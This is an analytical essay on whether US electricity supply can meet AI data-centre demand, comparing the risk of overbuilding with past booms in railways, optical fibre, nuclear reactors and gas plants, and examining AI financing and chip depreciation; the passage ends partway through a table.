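Solar developers will probably add less capacity than they planned. By November, EIA expected solar capacity to grow by 31 GW over the year. Batteries are doing better. Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026) reports 55.7 GW in service in September, up 18.2 GW from a year earlier.

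A gigawatt of solar panels can generate much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of gas turbines. EIA's figures imply that solar farms produce about a quarter of their rated output over a year and wind farms about a third. The 31 GW of solar and 10 GW of wind that EIA expects for 2026 should therefore generate about 95 terawatt-hours a year. That would cover most of this year's growth in generation, and about three-fifths of what AI alone would need each year at an 80% load.

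Data centres also run at night and on still winter mornings, so grid planners rate each type of plant by how much of its capacity they can count on when supply is tightest. PJM runs the grid for 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, including northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market. CSIS's 2025 paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* gives PJM's ratings as 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar.

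By those ratings, the 61.5 GW of solar, wind and gas in the 2026 plan amounts to about 15 GW of dependable capacity. Batteries would add some, though most can run for only a few hours. Meanwhile, owners plan to close 13 GW of coal plants by the end of 2027. The calculation is rough and probably underrates solar in places like Texas, where demand peaks on summer afternoons. But it explains why CSIS found that dependable capacity had stagnated since 2010 even as total capacity grew by 172 GW.

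The country could meet OpenAI's proposed target of 100 GW of new capacity a year and still lack dependable power in some regions. Developers planned to add most of that amount in 2026, mainly as solar panels and batteries, yet the PJM grid is still short of dependable power.

Gas plants would fix this most directly, but turbines are hard to get. Although a gas plant can take as little as a year to build, CSIS reported that turbine manufacturers already had orders running past 2028, so a new order would probably not produce power until 2030 or later. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, still listed turbine supply as an obstacle in October. Developers cancelled only 1.5 GW of the 51.6 GW of fossil plants planned at the start of 2025, so few are giving up their places in the queue for turbines.

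American developers installed more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, according to CSIS, or about 44 GW a year, seven times the plan for 2026. That pace is better evidence of what modern industry can do than anything from the 1950s. But turbine makers ran short of orders after that boom, which gives them a reason to be careful about opening new factories for this one.

Other delays come from the grid:

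- **Connections.** Data centres in northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven years, by CSIS's account. Even Texas, where connecting has usually been quickest, had a pause on new data centre connections in 2026.
- **Transformers.** These change the voltage between power lines and buildings. OpenAI's letter to the White House said that critical electrical equipment often takes more than two years to arrive.
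- **Permits.** SunZia, a 3.65 GW wind project in New Mexico, was due to start commercial operation in 2026. Its developers proposed the power line in 2006 and began building it in 2023.

Utilities have also lost practice at planning for rapid growth. A manager who joined one in 2005 could have spent nearly a whole career without needing to do it, whereas a manager in 1965 had seen little but rapid growth. Rhodium Group, a research firm, modelled data centre demand growing 30% faster to 2030 than it had assumed, and found that backlogs, connection queues and permits would stop developers from building much more generation in response.

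Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* gives a less worrying assessment. The insurer thinks planned plants look sufficient on paper, though data centres may take nearly half of the new capacity and leave little margin for electric cars or new factories. It assumes data centres will use about 9% of American electricity in 2030, the bottom of the Electric Power Research Institute's range.

### How the war economy avoided power shortages

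Power shortages in the First World War forced chemical, steel and metal plants in the Northeast to run below capacity, and the government prepared better for the next war. CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base* reports that electricity demand rose 68% between 1939 and 1945 without stalling war production. That is an average of 9% a year, slightly faster than the postwar expansion.

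Generating capacity rose by only about a quarter in those years, so utilities met the extra demand mainly by running existing plants for more hours. The Depression had left them with spare equipment. Today's grid also has plenty of idle capacity for much of the year, but CSIS thinks it has effectively none at peak demand.

The government surveyed the country's power capacity before the war and then controlled where new factories were built, so that those needing a lot of electricity went where it was available. It also made utilities join power pools, in which neighbouring companies connect their lines so that one company's spare capacity can cover another's shortage. Engineers from industry and the military improvised power supplies at individual factories.

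Controlling where data centres are built would probably help most now. AI companies choose their own sites, and CSIS expected nine states to hold 70% of American data centre capacity by 2030, including 34% in Virginia and Texas. Companies stay in Virginia partly because of its fibre networks. Training can happen almost anywhere, and some developers of training sites have already moved to states with quicker connections, such as Louisiana. High prices and long waits are therefore redirecting some construction, as officials did in 1942.

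Making weapons would put far less strain on the national grid than AI does. CSIS estimated that producing the materials for a long war in the Pacific would take 17.4 petajoules of energy a year, including gas and coal. That is about 4.8 terawatt-hours, or about half of what a 1 GW data centre uses in a year of running continuously. The estimate covers only some weapons and leaves out final assembly, so the true figure would be higher. The strain would be concentrated in PJM's region, which has about half of the country's aluminium and titanium capacity and the largest cluster of data centres.

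### Power stations built for uranium

The closest precedent for an AI campus with its own power supply comes from the nuclear weapons programme. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of the weapons, built two plants to enrich uranium, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio. They pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter atoms needed for bombs passed through slightly faster. The pumps ran day and night, so the plants needed a huge, steady supply of electricity, much like a data centre.

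Power companies built four coal stations mainly to supply them:

| Station | Builder | Plant supplied | Approximate size | Units entered service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shawnee, Kentucky | Tennessee Valley Authority | Paducah | 1.75 GW | 1953–56 |
| Joppa, Illinois | Group of private utilities | Paducah | 1.1 GW | 1953–55 |
| Kyger Creek, Ohio | Ohio Valley Electric Corporation | Portsmouth | 1.1 GW | 1955–56 |
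| Clifty Creek, Indiana | Ohio Valley Electric Corporation | Portsmouth | 1.3 GW | 1955–56 |

The four stations had a combined capacity of about 5.2 GW. At full output all year, they would have produced about 46 terawatt-hours, or 8% of the electricity Americans used in 1956. The plants' actual share was lower, because the stations stopped for maintenance and also supplied other customers. Still, the programme was very large for its time. The same 8% share of today's consumption would be almost 40 GW of continuous supply.

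The Ohio stations are the better guide to speed. A group of utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation in October 1952 and signed a contract with the commission that month. The first units ran in early 1955 and the last in 1956, so adding 2.4 GW took about three and a half years. A developer who ordered gas turbines in 2025 might wait longer than that for its first power.

The utilities took little risk because their one customer, the federal government, signed a 25-year contract and would owe charges if it left early. The contract let them borrow and order boilers straight away, without guessing how much uranium the country would want. An AI company with a strong credit rating could offer similar terms, but few have made commitments that long.

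### China's power supply

China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024, a difference OpenAI's letter calls the "electron gap". This exaggerates the difference in electricity supply because over four-fifths of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which generate relatively little electricity for their capacity. Electricity use is a fairer measure. China used a little over 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 5%, or 500 terawatt-hours, more than in 2024. American generation rose by 116 terawatt-hours in the same year, a ratio of a little over four to one.

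China adds more electricity each year than the 340 terawatt-hours the United States would add at its postwar growth rate, so the quantity alone does not make such growth impossible. China can do this because it never stopped building. Its factories for transformers, turbines and solar panels have had decades of large orders, its construction crews move from one project to the next, and its state-owned grid companies build long-distance lines to a national plan. The United States could buy more of the equipment from abroad, but China is the largest maker of much of it, and the US government wants to depend less on China.

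Columbia Business School gives projections in which data centres' electricity demand grows 170% by 2030 in China and 130% in the United States. Despite the faster growth, data centres would take only a modest part of the supply China adds each year, while they could take most of the growth in the United States. China's advantage is greatest if AI keeps growing quickly, because it could supply a very large increase without taking power from other users.

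### Ways round the grid

Companies that can't wait for a grid connection can generate their own power. In 2024 xAI rented trailer-mounted gas generators for its Memphis site, which cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power station would. ExxonMobil has announced 1.5 GW of gas plants with carbon capture that would supply data centres without a grid connection. *The Rise of AI*, a study from the National Center for Energy Analytics, forecasts that gas turbines and engines will supply most of the new demand on both public and private grids for the next two to five years. It forecasts a larger role after that for nuclear power, and for solar and wind with new transmission lines.

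A campus that generates its own power needs its own spare generators. If it uses 1,000 megawatts and buys 100-megawatt turbines, it needs ten running at all times, plus perhaps two more to cover maintenance and a breakdown, so it has to buy 20% more equipment than it uses. On a large grid, many customers share the same spares. The uranium plants had both their own dedicated stations and a connection to the utilities' networks. On-site plants also join the same queue for large turbines as grid power plants, though smaller engines come from other factories.

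Flexible demand would use existing capacity. American power stations have more than 1,300 GW of capacity, and EIA's forecast for their average output in 2026 is about 518 GW. Solar and wind explain part of the difference, but much of it comes from power stations that utilities keep for a few very hot or cold days. A data centre that agreed to cut its use on those days could connect without needing a new power station, provided the local lines could carry the load.

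The computing equipment in a gigawatt campus costs about $28 billion and lasts about six years, or about $4.7 billion a year. Turning it all off for 50 hours would therefore cost the owner about $27 million, compared with $4.7 billion if it sat idle for a year until the campus was connected to the grid. A company training a model can save its progress and pause, but one that answers customers' questions would have to send them to another site or run on batteries.

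Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new large customers to be able to cut their electricity use in an emergency, and aluminium smelters accepted similar terms in the 1950s. Such flexibility can only delay the need for new power plants, because supply is tight for more hours each year as more data centres connect. The first customers might have to switch off for 50 hours a year and later ones for several hundred.

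### Whether power is the limit on AI

CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity was the tightest limit on AI in America, and that hyperscalers couldn't get enough to run the chips they already owned. Berg and Ho of Epoch AI concluded the same year that a national project would run out of chips before power. Both could be right, since a government could move its project to the front of the queue for turbines and grid connections, which a company usually can't do.

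Evidence from 2026 suggests that power is scarce in some regions and not in others. In PJM's auctions, power companies promise to have plants ready for a future year. The auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs for reliable supply, EconoTimes reported in December. The October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that wholesale prices in PJM will rise 41% in 2026. Prices in most other regions have been fairly stable, and EIA expects a fall of 23% in part of the Northwest. A national shortage of generation would have pushed prices up almost everywhere. Wholesale prices don't measure the wait for a connection, though, so power could be cheap in a region and still hard for a new campus to get.

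Chips and memory are also scarce. Amazon attributed most of the increase in its 2026 spending plan to higher memory chip prices, and a buyer without the power to run the chips would have little reason to pay those prices.

Power may well become the tighter limit within a few years. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the hyperscalers' $800 billion of spending in 2026 would buy roughly 20 GW of data centres worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of chips sold each year grows 2.5-fold annually. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, as Berg and Ho assumed, the power that new chips need would still grow about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the chips sold in 2028 would need more than 60 GW, about as much continuous output as China adds in a year for its whole economy. Chip sales would probably slow before then, partly because power supply would grow too slowly.

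The most direct evidence of whether power limits the build-out would be a count of chips that companies own but haven't switched on. A growing stock of idle chips alongside long connection queues would show that power is the limit, while finished halls with working substations and no servers would point to a shortage of chips. The hyperscalers could publish both figures without revealing much about their models. Outsiders can already watch the price of sites with a power connection. If that price stays far above the cost of the land and substation while chip prices fall, owners are short of power. Outsiders can also watch where companies build. A rush to every region with spare electricity, however remote, would suggest that power is holding back construction, but not if new campuses were waiting beside available power.

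## How much past build-outs wasted, and who bears the loss now

Companies building for AI still complain that they can't get enough chips, memory or power. Builders in earlier booms had the same complaint, so it is weaker evidence against a later surplus than it seems. According to Sommers, a Minnesota lawyer, an official American survey warned in 1970 of "recurrent and spreading power shortage". By 1982 utilities had cancelled 100 nuclear reactors.

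### How a shortage becomes a surplus

Suppose a region needs 110 units of generating capacity and has 100. Five developers notice the shortage, and each starts a 10-unit plant that takes three years to build. Prices stay high while the plants are being built, so a sixth developer starts another 10-unit plant. When all six open, the region has 160 units and needs perhaps 120.

Each developer judged the shortage correctly but ignored what the others would do. Real builders often get demand wrong as well, usually by assuming that a few years of fast growth will continue. The longer construction takes, the more money they commit before they find out how much customers will buy. Even when they see the mistake, they may finish building, because a half-built railway earns nothing.

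### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised almost 9,800 more miles between 1844 and 1848, and companies had built about half of that by 1852. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts spending in the peak year, 1847, at about £44 million, compared with a total government budget of about £50 million. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Investors had seen the railway boom of the 1830s look like a failure in 1841 and then pay well by 1844.

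The new lines cost about 50% more than planned and brought in 30–40% less revenue than expected. Operating costs took half of that revenue instead of the expected 40%. Promoters had officially projected a profit of about 7% on capital. With all three errors, a line projected to earn £7 a year on £100 would have earned about £3.80 on £150, or 2.5%.

The table uses figures from Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*. The last column multiplies the two before it.

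| Year | Miles open | Revenue per mile | Total revenue (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

Total revenue rose throughout, so the industry looked healthy to anyone who watched only that figure. Accounting also hid the problem, because shares issued to build a new branch usually earned no dividend until the whole branch opened. If 100 of a company's 250 open miles were on unfinished branches, it could divide the profit from all 250 among the shareholders who had paid for the other 150. Dividends held up until 1849, when companies cut them sharply. By the end of that year, railway shares had lost 64% of their 1845 value.

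Ordinary shareholders took most of the loss. Established railways had bought or leased other lines at prices that assumed high profits, and had borrowed at high rates. The former owners of those lines and the lenders almost always did well, because the railways had to pay them before ordinary shareholders. Revenue per mile stopped falling in 1850, but investors remembered the losses. In 1860 almost nobody would buy ordinary railway shares, according to *Railway mania of the 1860s*, although towns again wanted new lines.

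Odlyzko thinks investors could have known by mid-1846 that the railways as a whole would disappoint them. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, judges them less harshly, finding that they predicted dividends well in the short term but badly further ahead. Both accounts fit an industry whose surplus appeared three or four years after investors had committed their money.

### Optical fibre around 2000

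In 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Traffic had grown almost that fast in 1995 and 1996, but by 1998 it was only about doubling each year. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, traced the 100-day figure to a WorldCom subsidiary. People familiar with the company told Dreazen that it had counted its network capacity as traffic.

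More than a dozen companies built networks based on that claim. Gerald Faulhaber of Wharton told Knowledge at Wharton that they laid cable where it was cheap, such as under the Atlantic, while nobody built the local networks that would have brought in traffic. Telecoms companies' yearly investment rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to the World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026).

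Dreazen reported that only 2.7% of American fibre was in use in 2002, but that figure exaggerates the waste. Companies laid spare fibres on purpose, because digging up a street costs far more than adding fibres to a cable. Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) quotes an analyst who thought the main routes had too little working capacity to meet demand. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* adds that networks need a lot of spare capacity to handle peaks in traffic.

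Prices are better evidence of a glut. They fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, or 88% in total. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reports that a ten-year contract for one line cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million in 2001. If owners had wanted to use every fibre, traffic that doubled each year would have filled the 2002 network in about five years. If traffic had grown by 40% a year, WorldCom's low estimate for 2003, filling the network would have taken almost eleven years.

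Shareholders and lenders bore the losses from the telecoms crash. Telecoms companies owed about $1 trillion at the time, and 23 of them went bankrupt. The crash also hurt suppliers such as Corning, the largest maker of fibre, which idled its plants and laid off 12,000 workers.

### Reactors planned before 1973

Electricity demand had grown 7–9% a year for utilities such as Northern States Power in Minnesota, so they had to double capacity about once a decade. Reactors took many years to build, so utilities ordered them for the demand they expected in the 1980s. Demand growth slowed after the 1973 oil shock.

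By the end of 1982 utilities had cancelled reactors with a combined capacity of almost 110 GW, or 45% of all they had ordered, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). They had already spent about $10 billion on these reactors, nearly 7% of their spending on power station construction over that period. Counts differ, and Power Magazine (2018) reports more than 100 cancellations out of about 230 projects, with nearly half of the cancelled reactors already under construction.

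*We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by a former Trump official, counts 253 reactor orders, nearly half of them abandoned, and blames anti-nuclear campaigners. But by its own dates, utilities had placed their last order by 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts as a cause of about half the cancellations and changing regulation as a contributing cause of 37, and states refused permission for six. These are the companies' own explanations, though the forecasts they filed at the time did fall.

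Most state regulators let a utility recover the cost of a cancelled reactor from its customers, typically over ten years, but without any return on the amount not yet recovered. The utility also deducted the loss from its taxable profit. On the Energy Information Administration's middle estimate, investors bore 28% of the cost, customers 30% and taxpayers 43%. Publicly owned utilities had no shareholders to share the loss with their customers, and six reactors owned by such utilities accounted for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion.

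Customers also paid for power stations that utilities had finished but did not need. Hill (2016), in *Excessive Entry and Investment in Deregulated Markets*, attributes much of the rise in electricity prices in the 1980s to idle capacity. The surplus was large enough that utilities built little in the 1990s, so it lasted 15 to 20 years.

### Gas plants around 2000

When about half of US states opened their electricity markets to competition, independent developers could build power stations without a regulator's promise that customers would pay. Between 1999 and 2006, the United States added over 250 GW of gas plants for more than $240 billion. Hill found that, allowing for demand and fuel prices, states that opened their markets each added about 600 MW more per year than states that did not, which he could not explain by need. He thinks developers built the extra plants because they copied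 each other, did not know each other's plans and could borrow cheaply.

Schaal's *Why it happened?* reports that developers at one point planned to add 380 GW to a 750 GW system. With demand growing 2–3% a year, that was equal to 14 to 21 years of growth. Engineering News-Record's *Power Reaches High Plateau* reports that almost nobody expected all of it to go ahead, but several analysts dismissed worries about a glut in late 2001.

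Developers' plans collapsed within months of those reports. But plants already under construction kept opening, adding 77 GW in 2002, 51 GW in 2003, 27 GW in 2004 and 20 GW in 2005, according to Power Magazine's *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days*. The surplus began to shrink in 2004, when demand growth exceeded new capacity for the first time since 1999, according to a speaker in Project Finance's *A new dawn?*. By 2006 planners expected spare capacity to fall sharply in eight of the ten North American grid regions. The national glut therefore lasted about four or five years, much less time than the glut that followed the reactors.

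Investors bore far more of this loss than they had with the reactors. Developers and their banks had counted on payments for keeping plants ready, but many never received them, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Business & Money*. Several owners went bankrupt. Hill estimates that society as a whole lost only $11.2 billion, under 5% of what the plants cost, because most of them worked and the country eventually needed the power.

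### AI spending and revenue in late 2026

No hyperscaler reports AI revenue in a form that outsiders can compare with its spending, but cloud revenue gives a rough test. Amazon reported cloud revenue of $33 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and Google reported about $15 billion. Those figures have since grown by 39% and 103% respectively, adding about $28 billion a quarter, or $114 billion a year.

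Amazon and Alphabet spent $223 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). If two-thirds of that went on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last twenty, the companies would need about $29 billion a year to recover the money, plus $22 billion in the first year to earn a 10% return. The extra revenue is more than twice the combined $51 billion, so the spending looks productive so far, although that revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and the chips that Google makes for other companies.

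They plan to spend about $420 billion in 2026, which by the same calculation works out to $96 billion a year before running costs. They will therefore again have to add more than $100 billion in yearly revenue, and still more to justify their 2027 spending.

Whether they can do that depends on their customers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest AI developers plan projects that cost far more than their profits. They therefore pay for computing partly with investors' money, some of it from the companies that sell them chips and computing. Suppliers have also promised to buy unsold capacity. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a $6.3 billion agreement under which Nvidia will buy any capacity that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, fails to sell before 2032. This revenue is real, but it could disappear if investors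 lost confidence.

The World Bank compares the old claim about internet traffic with a 2018 OpenAI analysis in which the computing used in the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months. That figure reflects how much computing developers chose to use rather than how much customers wanted to buy, so treating it as demand is close to WorldCom's mistake of counting capacity as traffic.

### The case that demand still exceeds supply

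Amazon says it has sold its cloud capacity into 2028, and Microsoft says late deliveries are holding back its growth. Full order books have been a poor guide to demand before. During the gas boom, turbine makers rationed production and took non-refundable deposits while yearly sales rose above 60 GW, according to RICHES's *Footnote to History*. But those buyers were developers, many of whom had no customers yet. Cloud customers are already using the existing capacity, which is better evidence of demand than a deposit.

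McKinsey's *Powering AI* concludes that companies are probably not building too many data centres and that the country will be 30–55 GW short of power by 2030. It forecasts 120 GW of new demand. Spare capacity would supply 40 GW and planned plants 100 GW, but 50–75 GW of old plants will close. If AI demand fell short, the new plants could replace the old ones, though this argument is much stronger for power stations than for chips. McKinsey also relies on the hyperscalers' healthy cash flow, but three of the five have since reported negative free cash flow for a quarter.

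Its figures on grid connections are less reassuring. Requests to connect large users add up to nine times the demand it expects by 2030. Many are duplicates, because developers apply in several places and build where they get power first. After the utility AEP introduced special terms for large customers in Ohio, requests fell from 30 GW to 5.6 GW. Even the contracted and near-certain projects come to twice McKinsey's forecast, so either developers will cancel many of them or the country will have too many data centres.

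Developers have already cancelled some projects. McKinsey counts 4 GW that developers postponed in the first quarter of 2026 because of local opposition. The Washington Examiner article says, without giving a source, that half of the projects planned for 2026 have been delayed or cancelled. Cancelling a project before construction starts wastes little money. Losses are larger when a utility has already built for the customer or when the developer stops halfway through construction.

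### Hyperion and the new lenders

Meta owned all of Hyperion, its campus of about 2 GW in Louisiana, until 2025, when it sold 80% for about $2.5 billion to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, which lends investors' money directly, outside banks and public bond markets. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the joint venture, called Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion cost in October 2025. Debt therefore funds about 90% of the project, while Meta's own debt was 25% of its assets by book value.

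Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029 under five leases of four years each, and it can leave some or all of the site when a lease ends. The owners will then sell whatever Meta gives up, and if the price is below a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

Lenders lose money only if Meta can't pay, so the rating agency S&P rated the debt one notch below Meta's own. Even so, Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow directly. Meta will pay the difference, more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, through its rent. Under this arrangement, accounting rules let Meta leave both the later leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet, although it is certain to owe one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta gains more than it pays, because shareholders value it as a software company that needs few physical assets.

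If AI demand collapsed, most of the loss would therefore still fall on Meta's shareholders. Meta would also have to provide the computing equipment, which would cost about $56 billion for 2 GW at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. British railways that leased other lines in the 1840s were in a similar position, and the owners of the leased lines did well while the railways' own shareholders did not.

Landlords without a guarantee are more exposed, because a company that owns some data centres and rents others will probably empty the rented ones first. The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had promised about $970 billion in future rent, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. Lenders to smaller companies face a different risk. Chicago Booth estimates that specialist computing firms have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and similar assets, and those chips would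 lose value fastest in a slump, when lenders would most need them as collateral.

### The warnings and the fall in share prices

In *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees found that private credit funds had lent over $200 billion to AI companies. The funds charged these companies about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost exactly what they charged other borrowers. Shareholders, meanwhile, were paying prices that only exceptional profits would justify. The BIS economists concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

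They called the risk to the financial system moderate, partly because the average fund had only about 5% of its loans in AI. They also found that growth fell by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. It fell most after the dot-com boom, which was small relative to GDP. AI spending has risen a great deal since they wrote.

The Bank of England was more worried by late November. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to sell over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it harder to tell who would lose if a large borrower failed.

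Share prices had already fallen. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Construction can continue for years after share prices fall. British railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, but construction spending peaked in 1847 and in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845. Investors had agreed to pay for their shares in instalments, and the companies kept collecting them. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments could similarly keep its spending up.

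### What the spending implies about expected profits

Wachter and Wachter assume that the hyperscalers invest only what they expect to earn back, and work out how productive AI must become to justify the spending. They start from spending of $155 billion in 2022 and an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027, a sevenfold increase.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity. For example, a factory with 100 machines might replace 10 a year. If a new technology makes 270 machines worth having, the factory must buy 170 more. Spread over three years, that is about 57 a year as well as the usual 10, so its annual purchases rise almost sevenfold while the number of machines it needs rises only 2.7-fold. Their full calculation also gives a rise in AI-sector productivity of about 2.7 times.

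That single jump would add about 5 percentage points in total to American economic growth by 2030. Allowing a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years widens the range to between 5 and 58 points. Even the lowest figure is far above economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 points over ten years.

Wachter and Wachter's method is useful for estimating what companies must believe, but not for judging whether they are right. Applied to Britain in 1847, it would have correctly shown that investors expected excellent profits from railways. It also treats the companies' investments as the decisions of a single careful owner. If five companies build for the same customers, each may be acting sensibly and their total investment may still be too high. The paper's warning that companies "risk bankruptcy" if profits don't grow to match their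 investment fits Oracle much better than Microsoft or Alphabet.

### Figures that would show overbuilding early

Revenue per gigawatt in service would be the most useful figure, but no hyperscaler publishes it. On British railways, revenue per mile fell for five years while total revenue rose. Similarly, 40% growth in cloud revenue would be a bad sign if capacity had grown 80%.

The rental price of a given chip would be the next best warning sign. Rents for older chips fall as better ones appear, so the warning would be a sudden drop across all models at once, like the fall in fibre contract prices between 1999 and 2001. Any payment under Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave would be a related sign, because it would mean that CoreWeave had capacity it could not sell.

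Companies sign leases on buildings before they know whether they will need them. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. If those commitments kept rising while new customer contracts slowed, Microsoft would be paying for buildings it could not fill. Companies report both figures, so investors could see the gap between them a year or more before the buildings opened.

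## What is left when the spending stops

A data centre that is empty when it opens may still be used later if it lasts long enough. Railways and power stations usually did. Track laid in the 1880s was still worth running in the 1920s, according to Kshirsagar, and locomotives and wagons lasted 20 to 40 years. When Samuel Insull's electricity companies collapsed in 1932, investors lost more than $2 billion, but generating plants of that period had working lives of 40 to 50 years. Spare capacity from the Depression later helped power the war factories.

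The AI build-out also includes long-lived assets, but most of the money goes on short-lived ones. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that about two-thirds of its latest quarter's capital expenditure had gone on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, Amazon's land and buildings rose from $123 billion to $155 billion at original cost, while its servers and networking equipment rose from $113 billion to $172 billion (Amazon, 2026). The buildings include warehouses, so equipment probably makes up a larger share of its data centres than of these totals.

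Amazon assumes the buildings will last up to 40 years, and Microsoft raised its estimate from 15 years to 25 in July, citing its operating history. But that history mostly involves ordinary servers, so it is a weak guide to the lifespan of halls built around AI racks, which draw at least ten times as much power.

### The dispute over chip life

Companies spread the cost of servers over the years they expect them to last, deducting part of it from each year's profit as depreciation. The longer the expected life, the smaller the annual deduction. For $1 billion of servers, it is $167 million a year over six years and $333 million a year over three. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the server lives that companies assume in their latest annual reports.

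| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 5–6 years | Cut from 6 to 5 for some equipment, January 2025 |
| Meta | 5–5.5 years | Raised to 5.5 for most equipment, January 2025 |
| Alphabet | about 6 years | None reported for 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2–6 years | None reported for the year to June 2026 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5, January 2023 |

On the same day, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for servers and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon attributed its decision to the faster pace of AI development. The change reduced Amazon's 2025 net income by $1.0 billion, while the longer life added $2.59 billion to Meta's. Meta had previously assumed four to five years, according to Hudson Labs, which compiles company filings.

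In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits by depreciating chips too slowly. He thought Nvidia's frequent new designs limited a chip's useful life to two or three years, and that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen them last, according to the National Law Review.

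Cooper (2026) defends the companies in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. A firm that plans to sell its servers after three years should count the resale price when it calculates depreciation, so its yearly charge may not differ much from that of a firm that keeps them for six. A firm that overestimates how long its equipment will last has to correct the error eventually, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early. However, a fast-growing company could report inflated profits for several years before then.

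The assumed lives also have a weak basis. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, points out that companies lengthened them between 2022 and 2024 for servers as a whole, when many data centres still ran mostly on ordinary processors, and then applied the longer lives to a growing number of GPUs. She expects companies that assume six years for GPUs to follow Amazon and shorten that figure.

### Failure rates and retirement ages

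Kedrosky's claim that heat destroys many chips within two or three years has little support in the available records. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster called Delta, which ran 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 895 days and 608 of the newer H100s for 146 days. Its operators replaced four A100s and two H100s, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, so it could easily be several times too low. But even if 5% of the chips failed each year, almost three-quarters would last six years.

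The 9% annual failure rate often cited as evidence that chips fail quickly comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted training 220 times. But Meta was counting interruptions rather than permanent failures, and technicians can clear most memory errors with a restart. Zeoli traces the other common figure, a lifespan of one to three years under heavy use, to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet engineer. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that its own AI chips are still fully in use at seven and eight years old.

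Cloud companies have also kept old chips for a long time. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. These ages count from each design's launch, so many of the individual cards were younger. Today's chips draw much more power, and nobody has run them for six years yet.

### What an old chip can earn

A working chip may still be too slow to be worth running, and rental prices are the best evidence of whether it is. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 by October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026, and the short-term price was $2.75 in September. According to Zeoli, Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for the older A100 in 2020, and the chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. That is still more than the cost of its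 power and space, about $0.40 an hour. In August, CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs to 2029.

Whether owners recover their costs at such prices depends heavily on when they bought. Zeoli considers an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and is rented out 70% of the time.

| Year of use | Cash earned after running costs |
| --- | --- |
| First | $32,500 |
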